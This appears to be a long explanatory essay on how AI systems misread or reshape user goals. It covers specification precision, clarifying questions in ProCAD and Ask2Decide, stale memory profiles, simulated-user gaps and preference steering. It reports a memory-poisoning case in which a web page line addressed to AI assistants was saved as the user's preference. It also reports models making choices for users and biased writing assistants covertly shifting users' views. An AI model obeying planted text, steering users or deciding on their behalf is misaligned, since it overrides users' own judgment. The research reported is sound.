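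SLR-Eval uses 58 real proposals, each with the objections expert reviewers later raised. The best of 23 agents, running Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the experts' objections were missed by every agent. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because agents get no credit for valid objections the experts missed, and an average of 15 reviewers discussed each proposal. Still, agents did worst on scope, rationale and high-level design decisions, where they averaged 11.1%. A system that writes neat specifications may therefore be worst at finding errors in the plan itself.

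### How precise to be

The same requirement can be stated more or less precisely. In prose, the clinic might write that patients should be able to talk privately at the desk. A builder would understand the aim but couldn't prove that the finished room met it.

An acceptance criterion adds a test that decides whether the work is done. For example, someone reads 20 sentences at the desk in an ordinary voice while a listener tries each seat in turn, and the work passes if the listener can't repeat more than one sentence from any seat. The test takes an afternoon and needs no expertise. To write it, the clinic also has to decide how much overhearing it will tolerate, which the prose left open.

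A formal specification states the requirement in a language with exact rules, so that a computer can check it:

> for every seat s: speech(s) ≤ background(s) − 10

Here speech(s) is the loudness, in decibels, of talk from the desk when it reaches seat s, and background(s) is the loudness of all other sound there. Given a floor plan and a model of how sound travels, a program could test thousands of layouts against this line before anyone moved any furniture. Its results would be only as accurate as the sound model, and a person still had to choose the value 10.

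The formula also has a gap, because a room with no seats satisfies it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the same mistake in a formal specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong," but a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. The specification also needed to require every shared element to appear in the result, just as the clinic's formula needs a second line requiring at least 18 seats.

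Lahiri says a specification needs to be both sound, meaning it accepts every correct result, and complete, meaning it rejects every incorrect one. To estimate completeness, a program can take correct results, introduce different errors into them and count how many the specification rejects. The clinic's system could do something similar before the manager reads anything, by checking whether any line on the list rules out a room with the chairs gone or the desk moved.

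Software specifications vary in formality, and the least formal is a single example. "Remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4" could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping both, which gives 1, 3, 4. One worked example shows which the user meant, and someone who can't program can supply it. Contracts are stricter and state rules that a program checks each time it runs, such as that no number in the result may appear more than once in the original list. Logical specifications are stricter still and make it possible to prove that the program meets them for every possible input. The most formal specifications are written in specialized languages and are complete enough for a computer to generate the program from them. Lahiri reports that one such system has produced formally proven software for reading 20 standard network formats.

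A formal specification can be valid and still mean the wrong thing. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested three models on turning "what if" questions about data into a machine-readable form. Of 1,215 specifications, 52% were right the first time. Of the 578 wrong ones, 58 failed to compile, so compiler errors revealed only about one in ten. For this reason, *TLA+-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models write formal specifications from plain descriptions, grades them first on grammar and then on what they describe.

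The person who made the request often can't catch such errors, because few people read these languages. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025) quotes an expert's estimate that everyone fluent in TLA+, one of the more popular ones, would fit in a large school bus. Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, so users who can't read a specification can't provide the best check on it, however precise it is.

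Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, doubts that most systems can have a complete formal specification. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* describes years of work on the PDF format, which has a maintained standard and billions of examples. Many real PDF files break the standard, and each PDF reader repairs them a little differently. The team's formal specification matched neither what these programs do nor an agreed view of what they should do. Formal methods have succeeded mainly with compilers, cryptographic code and similar components, which have clear boundaries and an agreed purpose.

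Galois also describes clients who are asked whether a specification should allow some behavior and reply that they have never thought about it. A formal language requires an answer even where the person has no preference yet, while prose lets them leave the case open until it matters. As a remedy, Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* proposes that an AI system offer candidate specifications, check them for consistency and let the designer choose between them in ordinary language.

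For the waiting room, most lines in the specification should probably be acceptance criteria, with a formal check only where a program is comparing many floor plans. The document should also keep a plain sentence at the top giving the aim, which is for nervous patients to feel calmer, so that a builder knows what to protect when two requirements conflict.

### ProCAD: when the answer is a number

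Mechanical parts are an easier case, because someone can compare the finished shape with the intended one. *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ProCAD, which turns written descriptions of parts into programs that draw them in 3D. A clarifier model turns the description into a corrected specification, and a coder model writes the program from it.

At each step, the clarifier either accepts the description or asks the user a question. In one example, the opening description of a mounting plate gives its holes a radius of 8, but the building instructions give a radius of 10. ProCAD asked, "For the circular through-holes, should the radius be 8 or 10?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same conflict but also asked the user to confirm the positions of the holes, which were already clear.

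The researchers define the reward for the clarifier as

> R = −CD(y) − λ C(h)

CD(y) is the Chamfer distance between the shape that program y draws and the correct shape. It measures how far points on each surface are from the nearest points on the other, so a perfect copy scores 0. C(h) is the burden conversation h places on the user, such as the number of rounds or words, and λ is the weight on that burden.

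Yuan and colleagues trained the clarifier on examples rather than directly on this formula, which describes the aim. They had a language model delete dimensions from accurate descriptions or insert conflicting ones, then trained the clarifier to imitate the right questions and the corrected descriptions. Slightly more than half of the 6,063 training examples were clear descriptions that the clarifier should accept without asking anything.

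On 2,469 test descriptions, ProCAD was compared with a system that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and also asked questions. ProCAD's mean Chamfer distance was 79.9% lower, at 0.63 thousandths compared with 3.10. Its share of invalid models, which would not run or produce a proper shape, was 0.9%, compared with 4.8% for the Claude system. When Claude wrote the program straight from the description, without asking questions, its mean Chamfer distance was 7.80 thousandths and 14.6% of its models were invalid.

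Most of the gain in accuracy came from better questions. Replacing only the clarifier, while Claude still wrote the programs, cut the error from 3.10 to 0.85. But it cut invalid models only from 4.8% to 4.0%, so most of the drop in invalid models also required ProCAD's coder. The median error was similar, at 0.09 for Claude and 0.08 for ProCAD, which suggests that the typical part was already fine and that ProCAD mainly avoided a few very bad ones. The researchers kept an ambiguous description only if the missing or conflicting dimension made the error at least ten times worse, so some gaps would matter less in ordinary use.

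In a smaller test, people wrote the ambiguous descriptions and answered the questions. ProCAD was still more accurate, with a mean error of 1.28 against 9.72 when Claude was the clarifier, but it no longer produced fewer invalid CAD models, as 12.2% were invalid with either clarifier.

Most of ProCAD's remaining failures came from asking too little. It resolved 98.2% of descriptions with one problem but only 77.1% of those with two. In a few cases, it asked the right question and got the right answer, but wrote the number in the wrong place, for example by swapping two coordinates. A read-back should therefore show the finished line of the specification as well as the reply it came from.

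ProCAD asks all its questions in one message. The researchers justify this by assuming that the user can answer any clear question correctly, so further rounds would only add to the burden. In a separate comparison using Claude, asking everything at once resolved 77.8% of the problems. Forcing a follow-up round raised that share by only about three percentage points and almost tripled the time.

The assumption is reasonable for an engineer who has the part on the desk, and the tests were designed so that it held, because the simulated users could read the correct description and the human annotators had both the description and a picture. The clinic manager has neither, and might give a wrong answer even to a clear question about noise and waiting. The system would then copy that answer into the specification and mark it "stated," and the error could go unnoticed until someone compared the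 document with what actually happens at the clinic on a Monday morning.

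## How systems misread the goal

A mistaken goal can get into the specification when the manager gives a wrong answer, but also when the system guesses without asking, asks about things that don't matter, or relies on what it remembers about the manager from last spring. Unlike steering, none of these changes what the manager wants.

### Assuming instead of asking

Deep research agents search for documents, read them and write long reports with citations. A doctor asks one about the benefits and risks of using tranexamic acid, a drug that patients can inhale as a mist, to stop bleeding. The doctor means bleeding after a tonsillectomy but doesn't say so, and the agent's report is largely about bleeding in the lungs. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case much like this in its study of these agents.

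In a study of what people leave out of their questions, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to one of these agents for two weeks. Whenever an answer disappointed them, they reworded the question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final version contained something the first had lacked. The missing piece was the scope (for example, a period or a population) in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

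The team then removed details like these from the questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the answers against what the full questions had asked for. With every such detail gone, scores fell by between 26% and 65%. On the largest benchmark, the agents responded to the stripped questions as follows:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
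| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On another benchmark, DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time, but it still asked in only 1% of cases.

The misreading would be hard to spot by checking the finished report, because the citations supported the agents' claims about as often as before. But fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more appeared in neither the question nor the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models were drawing on what they had learned in training instead.

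The agents were only partly at fault for failing to notice the gaps. A question about treating bleeding with an inhaled drug looks complete, and someone who wanted a general answer would find it odd to be asked about tonsils. The public version of DR Tulu also couldn't hold a conversation, so asking the user a question would have ended the job. Some gaps were easier to see, though, as when "a fungus" replaced the name of one species in a question about how temperature affects its traps.

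In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. This may only be because the agents noticed the worst gaps. Also, nobody had a chance to correct the assumptions.

People may also leave something out because they believe the system already knows it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees.

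One study tested small open models on standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks. Each model saw some of a person's goals and the plan that person expected, which relied on mistaken beliefs about the starting position. The model then had to name all the goals. None of the models asked a question first, which isn't surprising because the prompt told them to answer. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. In an average of 11% of its answers, it also named goals the person didn't have.

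Telling the models to ask questions had mixed effects. With one wording of the prompt, Gemma-4-26B's share of completely correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%. But Qwen got worse on four of the five types of puzzle, and the share of its answers with invented goals rose to 36%. Part of the problem was that the simulated user sometimes gave false information, such as saying that the incomplete list of goals was complete. Invented goals can do as much damage as missed ones. For example, if the clinic's system assumes that patients need somewhere to work, it may fill the quietest corner with desks.

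### Asking about the wrong things

One of the SpecBench agents sometimes stopped asking too early, but an agent that asks every question it is allowed can still miss what matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and the organization's records, which are incomplete or out of date. A person or a language model plays the operator, who knows facts missing from the records, such as that one van must be back by 10:00. The agent can question the operator before it submits a plan, and a program then checks the plan against the true facts.

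The benchmark gives each hidden fact a number for how much it matters:

> Δ_h = min_x max{ ℓ(x; θ), ℓ(x; θ_h) }

Here θ is the problem without the fact h, θ_h is the same problem with it, and x is a plan. The loss, ℓ, is 1 if the plan can't be carried out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The formula takes the larger of each plan's losses on the two problems, then gives the smallest of these across all plans. Unlike the value of information, it needs no probabilities.

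Suppose the clinic can do all the work in one Sunday for $5,000 or spread it over two for $5,500. The landlord may lock the building at two o'clock, which would make the one-day plan impossible, so that plan's worst loss is 1. The two-day plan is the best available if the landlord locks up and costs 10% more than necessary if not, so its worst loss is 0.1. The fact about the building therefore scores 0.1. A similar-sounding question, whether the landlord locks the bicycle shed at two, scores 0 because the answer affects neither plan.

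Ask2Decide includes many such look-alikes, called twins. It also shows that a fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the current price of glucose syrup cuts the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. As with the paired questions about text messages, a fact's importance can depend on other facts. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a value of 0 on its own and 0.141 once the agent knows everything else.

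With all the facts in hand, the four models tested produced first plans that couldn't be carried out on only 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask, the results were much worse:

| Agent | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't be carried out | Decision-changing facts uncovered | Twins uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
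| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, this small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these tasks and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. These tasks involve so many flights, ships or clients that an agent can't ask about them all. Tang and colleagues suggest using the planning software to rank possible questions. The agents already had access to such software, so they could have done this themselves.

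These failure rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. The researchers chose hidden facts that would spoil a plan made without them. The operator also answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?" This rule prevents the agent from getting every fact with one question, but a real dispatcher would probably answer a question like that. For the clinic, "Is there anything that could stop us from working on a Sunday?" might be the best question to ask.

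### Relying on an old or misapplied profile

A system that remembers the manager can skip questions they have already answered, but it may also keep following a preference they no longer have. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for this mistake, using six months of invented conversations for each simulated user. One user likes to explore questions through philosophical dialogue. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but she mentions only the new job. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

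The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Where a preference had changed, an average of 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Every model exceeded that 25% baseline, but the effect was small. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so the models were also bad at finding preferences that had stayed the same. The researchers made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history.

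Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, giving them only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

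Searching the history didn't help either. Someone who talks about a promotion usually doesn't mention how they like their questions answered, so a search for the preference misses that conversation. A standard keyword search found the relevant conversation for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

It is less clear that the models should have inferred the change. When three people read the conversation about the life event and knew the old preference, most of them picked the intended new one in 87% of 60 cases. But in a 13-week survey of 160 people, only 17.5% of the experiences they had planned were followed by large changes in several related preferences. An assistant that hears about a promotion should therefore ask whether the person's tastes have changed, which this test's multiple-choice format doesn't allow.

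A system can also misread the goal by applying a preference too widely, even when the preference is current. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, changing only what the system remembered about the user. In one case, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. A good answer warns about carbon monoxide, even if the user doesn't ask about it.

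When the memory included "Prefers short, simple answers," all five models left out critical points more often. The share of answers missing at least one critical point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A short answer can still include the critical points, as when Gemini kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer to the generator question.

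The same note led models to make choices for the user. Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's priorities, such as whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children. With a neutral memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With the note about short answers, Gemini did so in 38%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 15%, GLM-5.3 Flash in 10% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. Gemini told the family, "Take the train." Naming one option is the shortest way to answer, but the user hadn't asked the system to decide what mattered to the family.

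The note may not even come from the user. Cahyono had the models summarize a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved that line every time as the user's own preference for very short answers without warnings. Gemini then made 80% of the later choices for the user, and DeepSeek made 95%. Models can also turn a casual remark into a broader preference. When users said in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms, the models nearly always saved this, and GPT-6 Luna turned it into general advice to use gentle, reassuring language.

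Each scenario contains a risk that the user doesn't mention, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. The comparison of remedies is more widely useful. An instruction never to leave out crucial information cut the share of answers with undisclosed omissions to between 2% and 8%, but mostly because the models disclosed that they had left something out. Gemini still omitted a critical point in 58% of answers, down from 68%. Having the model list what the user must know before it received the profile worked better. This restored more of the missing content in four of the five models and cut the share of choices that DeepSeek made for the user from 60% to 15%. The clinic's system could likewise work out that lamp cords might trip patients before looking up how brief the manager likes answers to be.

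### Taking people's reasons at face value

Even a recent answer about what someone wants can be wrong, because people don't always know what drives their own choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort they took to write, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Afterward, people ranked these four factors, and urgency came first. But across the 750 choices, the correlation between urgency and how strongly people preferred help was about 0, while the correlation for effort was 0.597.

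A system designed around people's stated reasons would offer help with the wrong emails. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, slightly fewer than the 58.9% predicted by a rule that weighted the factors equally. A rule that used the pattern in their choices predicted 61.3%.

The misjudgment was less dramatic than the complete inversion Lai and colleagues describe, since people ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06. Urgency may also matter differently for different emails. Among urgent emails, people seemed to want more help with routine ones than with unusual ones. An average over both could hide this pattern, but the study was too small to confirm it. Still, people seem to have remembered their reasons differently afterward. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing,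 but in 66% of their comments at the end.

Taylor's advice to ask about purpose still holds, because people can know why they need a room without knowing which features will sway their choice. To learn which features matter, a system should ask the person to choose between concrete examples instead of asking how much quiet matters on a scale of 1 to 10. If the manager says quiet matters most but keeps choosing the room with the coffee bar, the system should point out the mismatch and let the manager explain it.

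### Why tests miss these mistakes

Developers could catch many misreadings by watching how people react to a wrong result. But most tests use simulated users, which tend to be more helpful than real people.

Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions of Ask2Decide. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it. A simulated user with ordinary instructions withheld the fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. An agent can therefore get the missing fact from a simulated user by proposing a bad plan, even if it has asked no useful questions.

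On the 22 tasks that both kinds of operator handled, first plans failed more often with the simulated user than with people (48.5% against 32.9%). Final plans failed slightly less often (6.1% against 7.6%), but that difference is too small to mean much. A bigger problem is that final results don't show how well an agent asked questions. On the full benchmark, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost none, but its average loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. The other three models began with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the first plan, which in the clinic may be the one the builder carries out.

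Customer service tests show a larger difference. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 tasks from a popular benchmark. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A simulated customer often opens with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person is more likely to say they need help with a return. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to human users, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another. In a small trial, telling a model how real customers behave made some habits more lifelike but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

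The benchmark's automatic scoring can also hide misreadings. The customers judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it passed had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of their judgments may be wrong because they couldn't see the company's database, but the automatic score isn't measuring whether they got what they wanted.

Simulated users also hide differences between people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran similar tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with a simulated user were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Replacing one simulated user with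 another could change an agent's success rate by nearly 9 points.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are with real users. Some of this gap must come from how they selected the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent had failed it in all five runs with a simulated user, so results with real users could only be the same or better.

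A simulated user may also catch errors that a person would let pass. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' replies with replies a model wrote in their place, after an assistant had agreed or disagreed with the user. Real users objected to 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. GPT-6 Luna, simulating the user, objected to 27.1% of both.

Luna, a simulated user, reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim, real users objected 12% of the time and Luna objected 58% of the time. Luna sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to hold. For example, one real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument when the assistant agreed. Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong. Another language model decided which claims were mistaken,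 so the exact figures are uncertain. Other simulators responded to disagreement more as people do, but several objected far too often. A test with a simulated user like Luna would therefore exaggerate how often people notice a wrong assumption.

Simulators built to imitate users do so more accurately than general models. Tang and colleagues used their human sessions to calibrate CalOp, which withholds the correcting fact in 48% of replies to a wrong plan, close to the human 43%. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human conversations and on 13 difficult habits, such as judging by criteria the user never states, changing requirements midway, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when leading general models played the customer. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate came within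 10.3 points of the 63.6% that Phan and colleagues give for real people. Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6% with real people, but their agent ran on the older GPT-5.2. If both papers are using the same measurement, some of the gap between general models and real people may come from improvement in the agent rather than from simulator error.

Phan and colleagues also trained agents by having them talk to the team's user simulator. These agents did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. That is encouraging, but all nine users were models. Zhou and colleagues propose an affordable check on such results. Researchers would first compare agents on a broad set of tasks using simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

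## How the exchange changes what people want

Steering is harder to notice than any of these misreadings. A manager who had no opinion about lamps before the conversation but wanted them afterwards will judge the finished room by that new preference and see nothing wrong.

### The wording of the question

Psychologists have found that two ways of asking about the same preference can produce opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. Each bet was worth about $3.95 on average.

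The students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should want at least as much money for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because 83% of the students never made the opposite reversal.

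Lichtenstein and Slovic think this happens because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number, so they give the odds more weight. Real money reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When 14 students played for cash and answered everything three times, they priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). For one typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other.

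The effect also occurs outside gambling. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a problem about two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives but spent more per life saved. When people had to choose, 67% picked the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally good. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have picked the program that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to favor the option that is better on the most important feature, which is easy to justify, whereas filling in a number forces them to work out a trade-off.

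The clinic's system could ask the manager to choose between 22 seats and a desk where nobody can be overheard, or it could ask how much money the privacy is worth. The first question may lead the manager to favor privacy and the second to favor the cheaper layout, and neither answer is automatically the true one. This complicates the earlier advice to learn from people's choices instead of their ratings, because choices have their own bias.

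Experience can reduce these reversals. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated them in experimental markets that gave people repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a manager gets when redoing a waiting room once a decade.

### The options offered and left out

A useless option can affect a choice. Huber, Payne and Puto showed in 1982 that adding an option that is clearly worse than one rival but not the other makes people more likely to choose the rival that beats it. Of the three layouts from earlier, B beat C outright, so the system could safely drop C. Leaving it in might push the manager toward B, although C gives no information about whether privacy is worth four seats.

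People find it harder to notice what a list leaves out than what it includes. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people writing with an AI assistant that favored one side of an issue. They felt in control because they could edit or reject anything. "I didn't feel any pressure as I can always change it," one said. The paper suggests that this feeling may have hidden the assistant's real influence, its biased selection of ideas. In the same way, a manager offered five lamplit rooms may feel free because they can reject any of them, but never considers a bare one.

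### The first thing shown

In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested whether it matters if people read an AI summary before or after customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers used positive and negative reviews, and made two versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use."

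On average, the summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in its own direction. The size of the shift depended heavily on placement. For someone with an average earlier rating, the researchers' statistical model implies these shifts:

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

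Part of the gap between positive and negative may come from the seller's description, because people who have just read a flattering account have more room to lower their opinion than to raise it.

The researchers expected the AI's summary to influence people more than the reviews did, but found no significant difference overall. They also expected people to side with the summary when the two conflicted, but people sided with the reviews. Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. So people did not treat the AI's text as especially authoritative, and it influenced them most when they had little other information.

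People also underestimated the summary's influence on them. In about 28% of cases, it influenced them more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. They made the opposite error in about 5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues measured the shift after each source but did not directly compare the final opinions of people who saw the same material in different orders, so it is unclear how much of the first impression survived. They also chose products for which personal taste matters little, and real summaries are usually less extreme than the ones they used. A manager deciding how a room should feel may be easier to sway, or may trust the pictures more than the text.

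An AI's first answers don't always affect how people judge its later ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. For some people the first three figures were all correct, and for others all three were wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. But they could check each figure against the table beside it, so the result may not apply to the manager, who has no such reference for the right kind of calm.

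### Fixation and sameness

A first example can also limit the ideas people come up with, an effect known as design fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) had 60 people sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. People who could use an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than people who couldn't, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original.

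Text from a language model can also make the ideas of a whole group more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with this help more creative and better written, but also more like one another. The most creative writers gained little or nothing in quality. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found the same loss of variety when they reanalyzed earlier brainstorming experiments. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle." In 2026, Kim and colleagues still found that the options their models offered tended to be alike.

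These experiments measured what people produced, which isn't quite the same as what they wanted. A designer can get stuck on an example and still dislike the result. The findings matter here because people usually form a preference among the ideas in front of them, and fixation leaves them with fewer ideas. People also can't tell from their own result that others got similar ones. Forty clinic managers might each be pleased with their lamps and armchairs, and only someone who visited all forty clinics would suspect that the system kept suggesting similar furnishings.

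### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A system can also draft a person's statement of what they want. Suppose the manager types "The room should feel", the system suggests "warm and homely, like a friend's living room," and the manager presses a key to accept it. The closest evidence on whether this changes what the manager wants comes from experiments on political and social opinions.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

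People's posts shifted toward the assistant's side by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), where the standard deviation measures how widely the posts varied. People in a hurry shifted most, but even those who spent four to six minutes on the task shifted by d = 0.34. Their opinions shifted less, by d = 0.22 with the favorable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which psychologists usually call small effects. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

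Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, and 30% did when it disagreed. Good arguments probably don't explain the whole effect. They should work gradually, but people's writing leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. If so, a manager who accepts "warm and homely" in the first line may come to believe they want a homely room and answer later questions accordingly.

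Participants took the survey soon after writing, so it can't show whether the shift lasted. The researchers also made the assistant as one-sided as they could.

A later, larger study found a similar effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that they shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

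Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that the assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions presented as ordinary text. Writing alongside the suggestions seems to have an effect beyond the information they contain. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, which makes it less likely that a label saying the AI may be biased would solve the problem.

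### A confident summary of "what you want"

At some point the system will summarize the manager's goal. If the summary is wrong, the manager might correct it, but might also accept it and even explain why it is right.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on 50 people who were comparing pairs of AI-written answers, a common way to collect data for training chatbots. Each person made 20 comparisons. After half of them, a second page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked why it was better. Four times per person, this page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

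People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One person had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it for "specific and accurate information."

That person's reaction wasn't typical. Only 21% of the explanations clearly defended the swapped answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it." Overall, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, so some people may have stayed silent out of politeness or to get on with a paid task. The coding was also strict, because calling the displayed answer bad didn't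 count as noticing the swap.

The experiment differs from a read-back of someone's own goals. The participants had no stake in the answers, and their preferences were probably weak, since they agreed with the existing judgments of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They could no longer see the other answer. They were also asked to justify the choice, whereas people given a read-back are asked to look for mistakes. Nobody chose again later, so the experiment can't show that anyone's preference changed.

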